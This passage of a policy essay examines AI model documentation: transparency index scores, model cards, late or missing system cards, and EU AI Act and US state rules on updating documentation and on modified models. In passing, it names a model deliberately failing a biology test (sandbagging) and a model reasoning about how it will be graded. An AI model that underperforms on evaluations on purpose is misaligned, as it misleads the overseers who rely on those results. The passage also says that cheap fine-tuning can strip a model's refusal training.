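The first is the list of companies. The index covered 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and four of the 13 were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The new ones did badly. xAI and Midjourney had 14 each, and the published group averages put Alibaba and DeepSeek at about 30. Leaving out all four, the 2025 average would be

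(13 × 40.69 − 88) / 9 ≈ 49

So the newcomers account for nearly half of the fall. Even 49 isn't strictly comparable with 58, since five of the 2024 companies had dropped out.

The researchers also changed the indicators for 2025, adding new ones and making several others stricter. The 2023 and 2024 editions had used the same 100 indicators, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains. Under the 2025 indicators, a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points. The scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only two to six points, so these companies may not have disclosed any less.

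Finally, the researchers gathered the information differently in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and on average each used it to disclose new information on about 17 indicators. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports and the researchers compiled the other six themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Mistral, one of those six, lost 37 points, more than any other company. Some of that loss probably reflects its decision not to take part.

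Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the three highest scorers. Meta lost 29 points, half its score, even though it submitted a report, and OpenAI lost 14. Several large companies seem to have become less open, though probably by less than the 18-point decline suggests. The ranking within 2025 is more reliable than the trend, although companies that wrote their own reports had an advantage there too.

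Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* looked at how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models on people and society once in use. It found uneven progress, and it warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. The EU's Model Report and Documentation Form both go to such recipients.

### Cards on Hugging Face and the AI Transparency Atlas

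The index covers only a handful of large companies, while Hugging Face hosts an enormous number of models from other developers. In the largest study of these models' cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards, which gives developers a weak self-interested reason to write cards.

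*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards more closely. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often in a sentence or two. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. Evaluation was one of the most neglected subjects in the earlier study and one of the best covered in this one, but this may not be a real improvement, because 100 cards are a small sample and the two studies counted differently.

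The same study found 947 different section titles. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even the licence appeared under eight. A person reading a card can cope with this, but a search for one heading would miss most of the relevant sections. A company that wants to compare the bias tests of 50 models before choosing one for its hiring tool would therefore have to read all 50 cards.

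Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic grader. For each checklist item, software searches the web for documents about the model being graded. Three language models then each classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority classification is used. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. The checklist gives 45 of its 100 points to dangerous capabilities and safety tests, 15 to training data, and 5 to hardware, software and energy together.

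The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety. Each of these is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

The Atlas's scores for individual companies are harder to accept. It puts xAI among the best, at about 80%, whereas xAI came joint last in the Transparency Index with 14 out of 100. The weighting explains part of the gap, because the Atlas rewards safety tests, while the index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, which xAI mostly doesn't disclose. The two projects also graded different xAI models. But the standard of proof must matter as well. The index gives a point only for specific facts, while the Atlas gives credit for whatever three language models rate as detailed,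 and all three may overrate the same confidently written paragraph.

Mamirov and colleagues took the Atlas's legal standard from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a company has met 80% of its legal duties.

I would trust the Atlas for its count of headings and subjects, which anyone can check, more than for its league table.

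### Late cards and missing cards

A card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when people are deciding whether to use it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it still had not published one a week later.

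Google published its six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company said that it publishes a short card for a preview and a full technical report for a finished family of models.

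In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

Google's distinction between a preview and a finished product makes much less sense for safety than for a feature that may change, because the public could already use the preview and a dangerous answer does the same damage whatever the label. Google has since done better, publishing a card and safety results together with Gemini 3 in November 2025, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, acknowledged. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* (2026) lists the Gemini 4 Argon card with the date 13 October 2026. California's SB 53 would now probably rule out a three-week gap for a frontier model, since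 it requires the transparency report by the time of release.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro. Its system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, did not cover Pro, which was slower, far more expensive and better at hard problems. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that OpenAI had released Pro with no public safety tests, even though it was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work.

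They had noticed the problem by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better, and they could find no published safety results to compare it with.

Readers quickly pointed out that OpenAI had explained its reasoning before, and the post now carries a correction. Pro is apparently the same model working on several attempts at once, with software that picks the best. For o3-pro in 2025, OpenAI had referred people to the o3 card. In its *GPT-5* card, OpenAI called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because the model was close to the High level and extra attempts could raise it to that level. The *GPT-5.5* card, which came after the dispute, follows the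 same policy of using the standard results for Pro, with separate tests in certain areas.

OpenAI's argument works for some properties and not for others. If a model almost never helps with bomb-making, running it several times and choosing the best answer probably won't change its character. Ability is different. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

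1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The selection software won't always pick the right answer, so 65% is an upper limit, though still far above 10%. This gap is presumably why OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, and the same reasoning applies to any model near a threshold.

Mahajan and the co-author thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards also covered it. Their narrower complaint, which still holds after the correction, was that OpenAI had published no results showing whether extra attempts made a difference, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had checked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had made a similar point about o3-pro. He argued that a *system* card should cover the whole system, and that a company that decides to skip the full assessment should say so.

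### Why companies withhold information

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and dataset construction. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such large models. Another explanation for such omissions, according to Mamirov and colleagues, is that good documentation takes a lot of staff time and involves teams that don't usually work together.

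Competition could explain much of what is missing. Companies disclose least about training data and computing power, and a rival could save a good deal of money by learning which data worked. Moonshot published its token count and architecture and went on competing, but it had less to lose because an open-weight developer has already given away the architecture. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but fewer rivals are trying to copy IBM's models, so the same disclosure might still hurt OpenAI.

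Competition doesn't explain why figures on the overlap between training data and tests are missing. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, knowing this would hardly help a rival, though it would give customers a reason to discount the score. Overlap is hard to measure because the training data may contain a question reworded or translated, but a rough figure would be better than none. OpenAI's remarks about its hacking benchmark suggest that companies can say something useful about overlap when they want to.

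Security is a good reason to leave out some specific details. In one test, Astra found ways to break out of software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected programs because nearly all the flaws were still unknown to their makers. It can publish the names once the makers have fixed the flaws. Security seems a weaker reason to withhold a parameter count, since anyone who stole the model would learn its size anyway.

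Fear of misuse does not seem to be the main reason for these omissions, because the Astra card's sections on biology and hacking are among its most detailed. The missing facts would help someone build a powerful model, not misuse this one. OpenAI may have had a similar concern in 2023 when it referred to safety implications, because publishing training methods could help a careless developer catch up. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but a poor one for withholding total compute, which reveals the size of the budget and not how the company used it.

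Customer demand probably matters more than any of these reasons. The companies at the top of the index sell to businesses that want documentation before they sign a contract, while companies that sell mainly to consumers don't face that demand. Wan and colleagues found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

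As a compromise on disclosing model size, a company could publish in its model or system card the same parameter range and approximate compute figure that the EU Code specifies for national authorities. Rivals have probably guessed these figures already, and everyone else would have some idea of which laws apply to the model.

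## When documentation must be updated

A card or report describes a model as it was when the company tested it. A downloaded model stays the same until someone alters the copy, but a company that serves a model over the internet can change it at any time without changing the name customers use to request it. The company may train the model further, which changes its weights, or it may leave the weights alone and add a tool, rewrite the system prompt, or loosen the filters. Any of these changes could affect the scores that the hiring tool gives to job applicants.

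In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ from the score in Sol's own card, even though both cards use the same name for the model.

### New model or new version

Under EU law, a new model needs its own documentation, but for a new version of an existing model the provider only has to update the existing documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish the two by the "large pre-training run", the main training run on a large amount of data that gives a model its general abilities. A model's lifecycle begins when that run begins. Anything the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model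 afterwards is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model, whether it happens before or after release. A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model for its own purposes.

The Commission's April 2025 draft was stricter. It would have presumed that a provider had a distinct new model if the provider's own changes used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test in the final version applies only to companies that modify another provider's model. A provider can now use more compute on further training than it used on the original run and still have the same model.

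The final rule is easy for providers to apply because they know when they started each pre-training run. It also stops them from resetting the compute total by renaming a product. The rule is harder for outsiders to apply because a product's name doesn't show which run it came from. A company can sell two versions from one run as "4" and "5", or start a new run and keep the old name.

The Commission's guidelines leave some cases unclear. If a provider merges weights from two pre-training runs, it must add up the compute used for both, but the guidelines don't specify which model's documentation it should update. The Commission chose a broad meaning of "model" partly because developers merge the weights of several models or use distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

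### Updating the Model Documentation

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* requires signatories of the Code to update their Model Documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including those in new versions of the same model. It doesn't define "relevant" or set a deadline. The natural test is whether an answer on the Form is still true, which works well for entries such as the licence or maximum input size.

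This works badly for changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose the hiring company's supplier trains its model on new conversations, and the model begins to give older applicants lower scores. The architecture, licence and formats stay the same. The supplier would have to revise its figures for data and compute, but only the authorities can ask for those. The hiring company might see a changed sentence about how the supplier cleaned its data. The lower scores would not appear anywhere, because the Form has no item for test results. A rewritten system prompt would not appear either.

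Measure 1.2 entitles downstream providers to the latest version of the information meant for them. It doesn't explicitly require the model provider to tell them when that information changes, so a careful downstream provider would ask for notice of updates in its contract.

The hiring company has a legal reason to want that notice. Its tool will be a high-risk system, and substantially modifying such a system can require a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements), according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says that the high-risk rules will apply to recruitment from December 2027, and will cover a tool already in service before then only if its design later changes significantly. If a new version of the underlying model counts as such a change, the hiring company could come under the rules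 because of an update it neither made nor knew about.

Signatories must keep previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. Updating the documentation doesn't restart this period, so the later a version is replaced, the less time it must be kept afterwards. If a model is released in September 2026, the provider must keep a version it replaces in 2027 for about nine more years, but one it replaces in 2035 for only about one.

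Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from unintended alterations. It encourages them to follow established technical standards but doesn't name any. A sensible system would log who changed each entry and when, and prevent staff from overwriting old copies. Measure 1.3 mentions only unintended alterations, but a signatory that deliberately rewrote an old version would breach its duty under Measure 1.1 to keep that version. The AI Office would have trouble noticing the change unless it had received a copy beforehand.

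### What triggers a new Model Report

The rules are more precise for models with systemic risk. Measure 7.6 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The chapter gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground for an update | Invented example |
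|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed as defeating its justification has come about | Thieves copy the weights and run them without the company's monitoring |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies, or access to tools and computing power change materially | The company lets the model reason ten times longer on each task |
| People use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways | Laboratories connect a chatbot's model to their equipment |
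| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | A rival's comparable model breaks into a hospital's network |
| New evidence or better tests suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Researchers find that the model deliberately failed a biology test |

Several of these can make a report out of date even if the company does nothing, so the company has to keep looking for them. The chapter requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also run lighter tests at points they choose, defined for example by time, training compute or the number of people with access.

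Outsiders can't easily tell how well providers keep their documentation up to date. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk. It also finds that evaluations less consistently cover trusted-access programmes, which give selected users special access to a model. Opening such a programme can change a model's risks without changing its weights, so it is easy to overlook as a reason to update the documentation.

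A company that discovers a problem must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". If a planned change requires an update, the company must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. It doesn't have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

A company's most capable models on the market also need an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

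- The model's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and resources haven't changed since the last report or update.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

Under the third exception, a model can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 and meets the chapter's other conditions. A company might therefore skip an update by comparing its model with one that has no Model Report.

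The duty to update every six months also stops once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it. A company that often releases stronger models may therefore rarely have to make a scheduled update, and the AI Office would depend on the company noticing one of the other grounds for updating.

Each updated report includes a date, a version number and a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the report. Under Measure 7.7, the company must provide the update to the AI Office within five business days of the necessary internal approvals. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs providers to submit these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform.

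To avoid holding up a release, the company may deliver the report or update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for going ahead and any developments that could affect AI risks more widely. It can omit the test results, so the Office might wait three weeks for the evidence behind those reasons. The extension covers only delivery, so the company must still finish assessing a deliberate change before release.

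### A model that crosses the threshold

Suppose that the company with the 73-billion-parameter model used no private synthetic data, so its training compute is 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It has sold the model in the EU since September 2026 and now plans to train it on another 9.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 7.3 × 10^10 × 9.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total training compute will be 6.6 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the Commission's draft, this would have been a new model, because the extra training uses about 60% of the original compute. Under the final guidelines it is the same model, so the company updates its existing record.

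With the earlier assumptions about chips and energy, the new run takes about 39 days on 3,000 chips and uses about 3,300 megawatt-hours. The AI Office's figures change as follows.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| Training time | 60 days; 2 × 10^5 hardware days | 100 days; 3 × 10^5 hardware days |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
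| Training energy | 5.5 × 10^3 MWh | 8.8 × 10^3 MWh |

The company must also rewrite its descriptions of the training process and the data, and update the public summary of training content. In the figures given to a national authority, compute would change to 10^25, but the token count, rounded to one significant figure, would stay at 2 × 10^13. The figures given to the downstream provider would not change.

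The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It learns this when it commits to the plan, so it can't wait until the run crosses the threshold on about day 33. For this reason, the Commission expects providers that start below the threshold to keep tracking their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

In the notification, the company gives the compute to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. The guidelines allow an error margin of 30%, so the true total could be from about 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The company must still notify because its best estimate is above the threshold. A company with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would not have to, although its true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

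Some rounds of further training also use more compute than they seem to. If a company has a model write 100 answers that are not made public and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts towards the total. Compute used for tests and failed experiments doesn't count.

A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter must have a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification. It must also complete a full risk assessment and write its first Model Report. The example schedule below uses invented dates.

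| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company approves the training plan |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission; the run begins |
| 12 April | Last day to approve the Framework |
| 17 April | Total compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework |
| 23 April | The run ends |
| 1 June | Planned release; assessment complete, Model Report or interim report submitted |
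| 22 June | Last day for the full report if the company used the 15-day extension |
| 1 December | Six-monthly update due, unless an exception applies |

The release date involves some interpretation, because the chapter makes the first Model Report due when a model reaches the market, and this model did so in September 2026, when it did not need a report. The rule that companies must assess deliberate changes before release is the best guide to what the company should do. The company's legal duties under Article 55 of the AI Act begin earlier, in April, when the compute passes the threshold.

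The old version is still on sale, and the European Commission treats it as the same model as the new one, so it now belongs to a model with systemic risk even though the company hasn't changed it. When assessing risk, the Commission generally counts the most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions as part of the model. The company should probably include the old version in its report if many customers still use it.

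The company can contest the classification by arguing in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It would have a reasonable case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and how well it performs on benchmarks. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission holds that a model that needs safeguards still carries the risk.

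Making the argument doesn't suspend the company's duties. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the company hears of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Another long training run might be such a change.

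If the company had released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, crossing the threshold would also end its exemption, and it would have to write the full technical documentation for the first time. The documentation would have to include details of the original training run, which the company might no longer have if it hadn't recorded them.

### "Substantially modified" in the American laws

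California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York and Illinois use the same trigger. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" by an amount of compute, a change in test scores or a list of examples. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification requires a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so their customers may not learn how they decide.

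Letting each company write its own definition has some merit, because a fixed figure would soon be out of date and companies would design their updates to stay just below it. Publishing the definition also lets the public hold a large developer to it. But two companies could make the same change and only one would publish a report.

It is also unclear which changes modify a *model*. New weights clearly can, but a developer could argue that a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt changes only the product around the model. The EU's Measure 7.6 avoids most of this argument by referring directly to tools and computing power.

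The EU rules also cover changes outside the company. If researchers showed that a company's biology tests were invalid, the company might have to update its Model Report in Europe, but California would not require a new transparency report until the model's next substantial modification. Someone might argue that leaving an old safety claim online broke SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the claim had become misleading. The company could answer that the claim was reasonable when it was published.

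California's trigger is better for the public in one respect, because the new report must be published by the time the modified version is released and anyone can read it, while people outside the AI Office may never see an EU update. Even after its second training run, the model in the example would be too small to fall under any of the three state laws.

### Older models and retired models

The EU's grace period for older models, which ends on 2 August 2027, covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released before August 2025. The chairs of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter named these three as examples of models with systemic risk.

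The European Commission applies the later deadline to the whole lifecycle of such a model. A provider could therefore release a model in July 2025, retrain it every month for two years, and still have until August 2027 to document it. A competitor that released a newly pre-trained model in September 2025 had to document it immediately, even if the two models were equally capable in 2026. This unequal treatment is the least attractive result of the broad definition of a model, but it will matter much less after August 2027.

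According to the Commission, providers don't have to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible, if information about the data is missing, or if finding that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and the public summary of training content. A provider that withdraws an old model before the deadline may never have to document it, though the guidelines don't address that case.

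When a company stops making a model available, it no longer has to monitor the model or make the six-monthly update. It must still keep its records until the ten years are over. Information about serious incidents has a separate retention period of at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. The company must also keep protecting the weights from theft until it securely deletes or publishes them, because a stolen copy of a retired model would still work just as well.

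Open-weight models are harder to retire. The provider can remove the download link, but people who already have the weights can go on using them. The Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle, and documentation has to stay up to date throughout the lifecycle, so the provider's duty might last as long as anyone runs a copy. A provider can hardly be expected to know when the last copy stops running. In practice, it could add the date of withdrawal and any known faults to the documentation, and then stop updating it.

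### How companies record changes

OpenAI added six dated entries to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, the month of its release.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained which alignment tests it built after training, and added limitations |
| 9 September | Revised the section on the model reasoning about how it will be graded, and removed a chart |
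| 22 September | Corrected scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 22 September | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests, with new results in an appendix |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

Some of these changes affect how much a reader should trust the card. In the first entry, OpenAI also states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. People who read the card on the day of release, when interest was probably highest, didn't have that clarification.

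The log is useful but incomplete. It records that the HealthBench scores changed but omits the old values, so a reader needs an earlier copy of the card to tell whether the error was large. It also covers only changes to the card. The entry on dots shows when OpenAI documented a new use of Astra, but a customer can't tell from the log whether the weights, filters or system prompt behind the name "GPT-6 Astra" changed during September.

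In an earlier case, OpenAI updated a system card 24 days after it updated the model. On 3 October 2025, it changed the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default, partly to improve responses to people in distress. On 27 October, it published an addendum to the system card comparing the new version with the one from 15 August on sensitive conversations. Until then, the published safety results were for the previous version.

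The update was meant to make the model safer, and delaying it until the addendum was ready could have harmed users. OpenAI could still have posted a short note on 3 October saying that the model had changed and new results would follow. The EU Code would not necessarily have required anything more, because an improvement of this kind may not undermine the reasons for accepting the model's systemic risks.

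Anthropic and Google often record changes by publishing a separate card for a new numbered release. This gives the record a clear date and name, but it can leave the information spread across documents, as happened with Anthropic's revised view of alignment risk. Some of Google's cards refer readers to an older card, so a later correction to the older card could change what readers learn about both models.

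Outsiders can check for unannounced edits by saving copies of a page and comparing them. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, compared copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page from 2 and 5 September 2026 and stored a hash of each. Only links to related articles had changed. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity but began its summary by saying that OpenAI had revised the system card.

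That result is less reassuring than it looks because the tracked text, at only 14 sentences, was apparently just the web page that introduces the card. A changed test score would appear in the full card. Trackers of this kind also can't cover confidential documents, and an unchanged card doesn't show that the model has stayed the same.

### Prompt updates and the cost of testing

Customers and regulators would like every change documented immediately, but a full assessment takes time and staff. Suppose a provider changes its model every week, and a full assessment takes ten people four weeks. Fully assessing every change would take 52 × 40 = 2,080 person-weeks a year, or about 45 full-time staff. If the provider instead spent one person-week on automated tests of each change and fully assessed only six changes a year, it would need 52 + 240 = 292 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff.

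Delay may be a bigger problem than wages. A provider that finds its model can be tricked into explaining how to make a weapon should fix the fault immediately. If it had to finish a four-week assessment first, the faulty version would stay online in the meantime. The Code sensibly requires an assessment before release only when the change undermines the existing justification, which a simple repair shouldn't do. Providers could abuse this by including a new capability in an update they describe as a repair, so the AI Office should judge updates by what they do.

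Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by one percentage point, a provider that compares each version only with the one before will never see a material change, even though the rate has risen by 20 points. The provider should compare every new version with the last one it assessed in full. The Code supports this approach, at least for the six-monthly update, because the exception for unchanged models depends on what has changed since the last report or update that the AI Office received.

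The current EU approach of light tests for most changes and full assessments for important ones seems right to me, but the provider decides which changes are important. The AI Office could reduce that problem by asking for a list of all changes since the last report, including those the provider considered too small to report, with the light test results for each. A provider that runs these tests automatically could produce the list with little extra work.

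Customers need something simpler: a dated name for each version and a notice when the version behind a familiar name changes. The hiring company could then rerun its own sample applications before relying on new scores. A provider can send the notice on the day of the change, without waiting for any safety assessment.

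## Documentation for modified models and machine-readable records

Companies often modify models that someone else made. They fine-tune a model, merge its weights with another model's, or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't settle who must document the model after such a change. The Commission issued guidelines to try to settle this.

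### The one-third test

According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In its FAQ, however, the Commission treats the one-third figure as the deciding test and says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

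The 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would reach it after training the model on about 5 trillion more tokens.

| Change to the model | Training compute | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 200,000 job applications of 2,000 tokens, three times over | 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.008% | No |
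| Further training on 1 trillion tokens of medical text | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% | No |
| Further training on 9.1 trillion tokens | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 60% | Yes |
| Quantisation without further training | None | 0% | No |
| Averaging the weights with those of another model | None for the averaging itself | Unclear | Unclear |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. People who modify large models would have reached a threshold set at a fixed number of operations much sooner than people who modify small ones.

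The test is hard to apply to merged models. Since the training of all the merged weights counts towards the systemic-risk threshold, two models of 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.3 × 10^25. Anyone with a suitable server could therefore produce a model above the threshold in an afternoon. It is unclear whether the same sum counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, that person becomes a provider with all the duties that apply to the most capable models; otherwise, the merged model may have no provider responsible for it as a whole. The guidelines also contain no rule for counting compute when both models descend from the same original, whose training would otherwise count twice.

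Distillation probably falls outside the test when the smaller model starts from fresh weights, because the company has developed a new model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens generated by the 73-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about half the threshold for general-purpose models. The compute used to generate those tokens counts only towards the systemic-risk threshold. The small model could therefore be trained almost entirely on the large model's output without anyone having to document this.

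When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it can be unclear who modified it, because the customer supplies the examples but the original provider usually runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A later AI Office FAQ also links responsibility to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

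### When the original compute is secret

A modifier often can't calculate a third of the original model's compute, because the standard information for downstream providers doesn't include the compute figure. If the modifier can't reasonably know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

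For the 73-billion-parameter model, the substitute threshold is 66 times lower than the true one. A modifier would reach it after training on only 76 billion tokens, so the original company's secrecy could leave its customer with legal duties it wouldn't otherwise have. The customer might avoid this by making a rough estimate. If it has the weights, it can count the parameters, and the public summary of training content would show that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. These figures imply at least 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of which is 1.5 × 10^24.

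### What the new provider records

A modifier that becomes a provider documents only its modification, both in the technical documentation and in the information for downstream providers. Its copyright policy and public summary cover only the added data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

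The run of 9.1 trillion tokens shows how this can leave a gap in the documentation. In the previous section, the original company did this training itself. If another company does it, that company becomes a provider. Because it started from existing weights, its total training compute includes the original training and again exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. It must then assess the model's risks without having seen the first 15 trillion tokens of training data. If the original company released its model under a qualifying open-source licence, it never had to write technical documentation, and the only such record might cover just the last two-fifths of the training.

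### What goes unrecorded below the line

Below the threshold, the modifier doesn't have to document the model, and the original provider can hardly record changes that it doesn't know about. The company that trains on medical text uses more than four times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission would presume a model built from scratch to be general-purpose. If it had used this much compute to build a new model, it would have to publish a summary of its training data, but as a modifier it doesn't have to, even if its trillion tokens include patients' letters.

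Other rules cover some of these cases. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company with the hiring tool will have to explain how it modified the model, because Annex IV covers the use and modification of pre-trained systems. A company that fine-tunes the same model to write advertisements has no such duty.

The Commission had good reason to set a high threshold, because Hugging Face hosted 2.3 million models in December 2025 and a low one would have turned thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters for safety. Training the 73-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, at 500 tokens each, would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold. That may be enough to undo much of the model's training to refuse such requests.

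For models with systemic risk, the original provider is supposed to cover this danger. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That doesn't help someone who downloads an altered copy and wants to know what changed. A short public notice from anyone who distributes a model with its safeguards deliberately removed would take almost no effort, and I think the guidelines should have recommended one regardless of how much compute the modification used.

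### A proposed safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face model cards and found little information about the models' ancestry. They argue that better cards are necessary but not sufficient, and they want developers of open-weight models to publish three documents that agree with each other: a safety card, an acceptable use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding.

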